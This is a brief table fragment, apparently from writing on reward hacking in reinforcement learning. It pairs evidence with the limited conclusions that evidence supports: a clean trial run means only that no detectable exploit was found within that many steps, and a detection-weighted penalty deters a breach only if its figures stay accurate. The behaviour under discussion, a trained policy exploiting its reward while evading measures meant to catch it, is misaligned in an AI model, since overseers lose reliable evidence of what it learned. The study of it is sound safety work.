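| A full-size trial run showed no fall in the held-out measures | This policy did not find a harmful exploit that those measures could detect within that many steps |
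| A calculation showed that a penalty exceeds the largest possible gain divided by the detection rate | That breach does not pay on average, as long as both figures are right and stay right during training |
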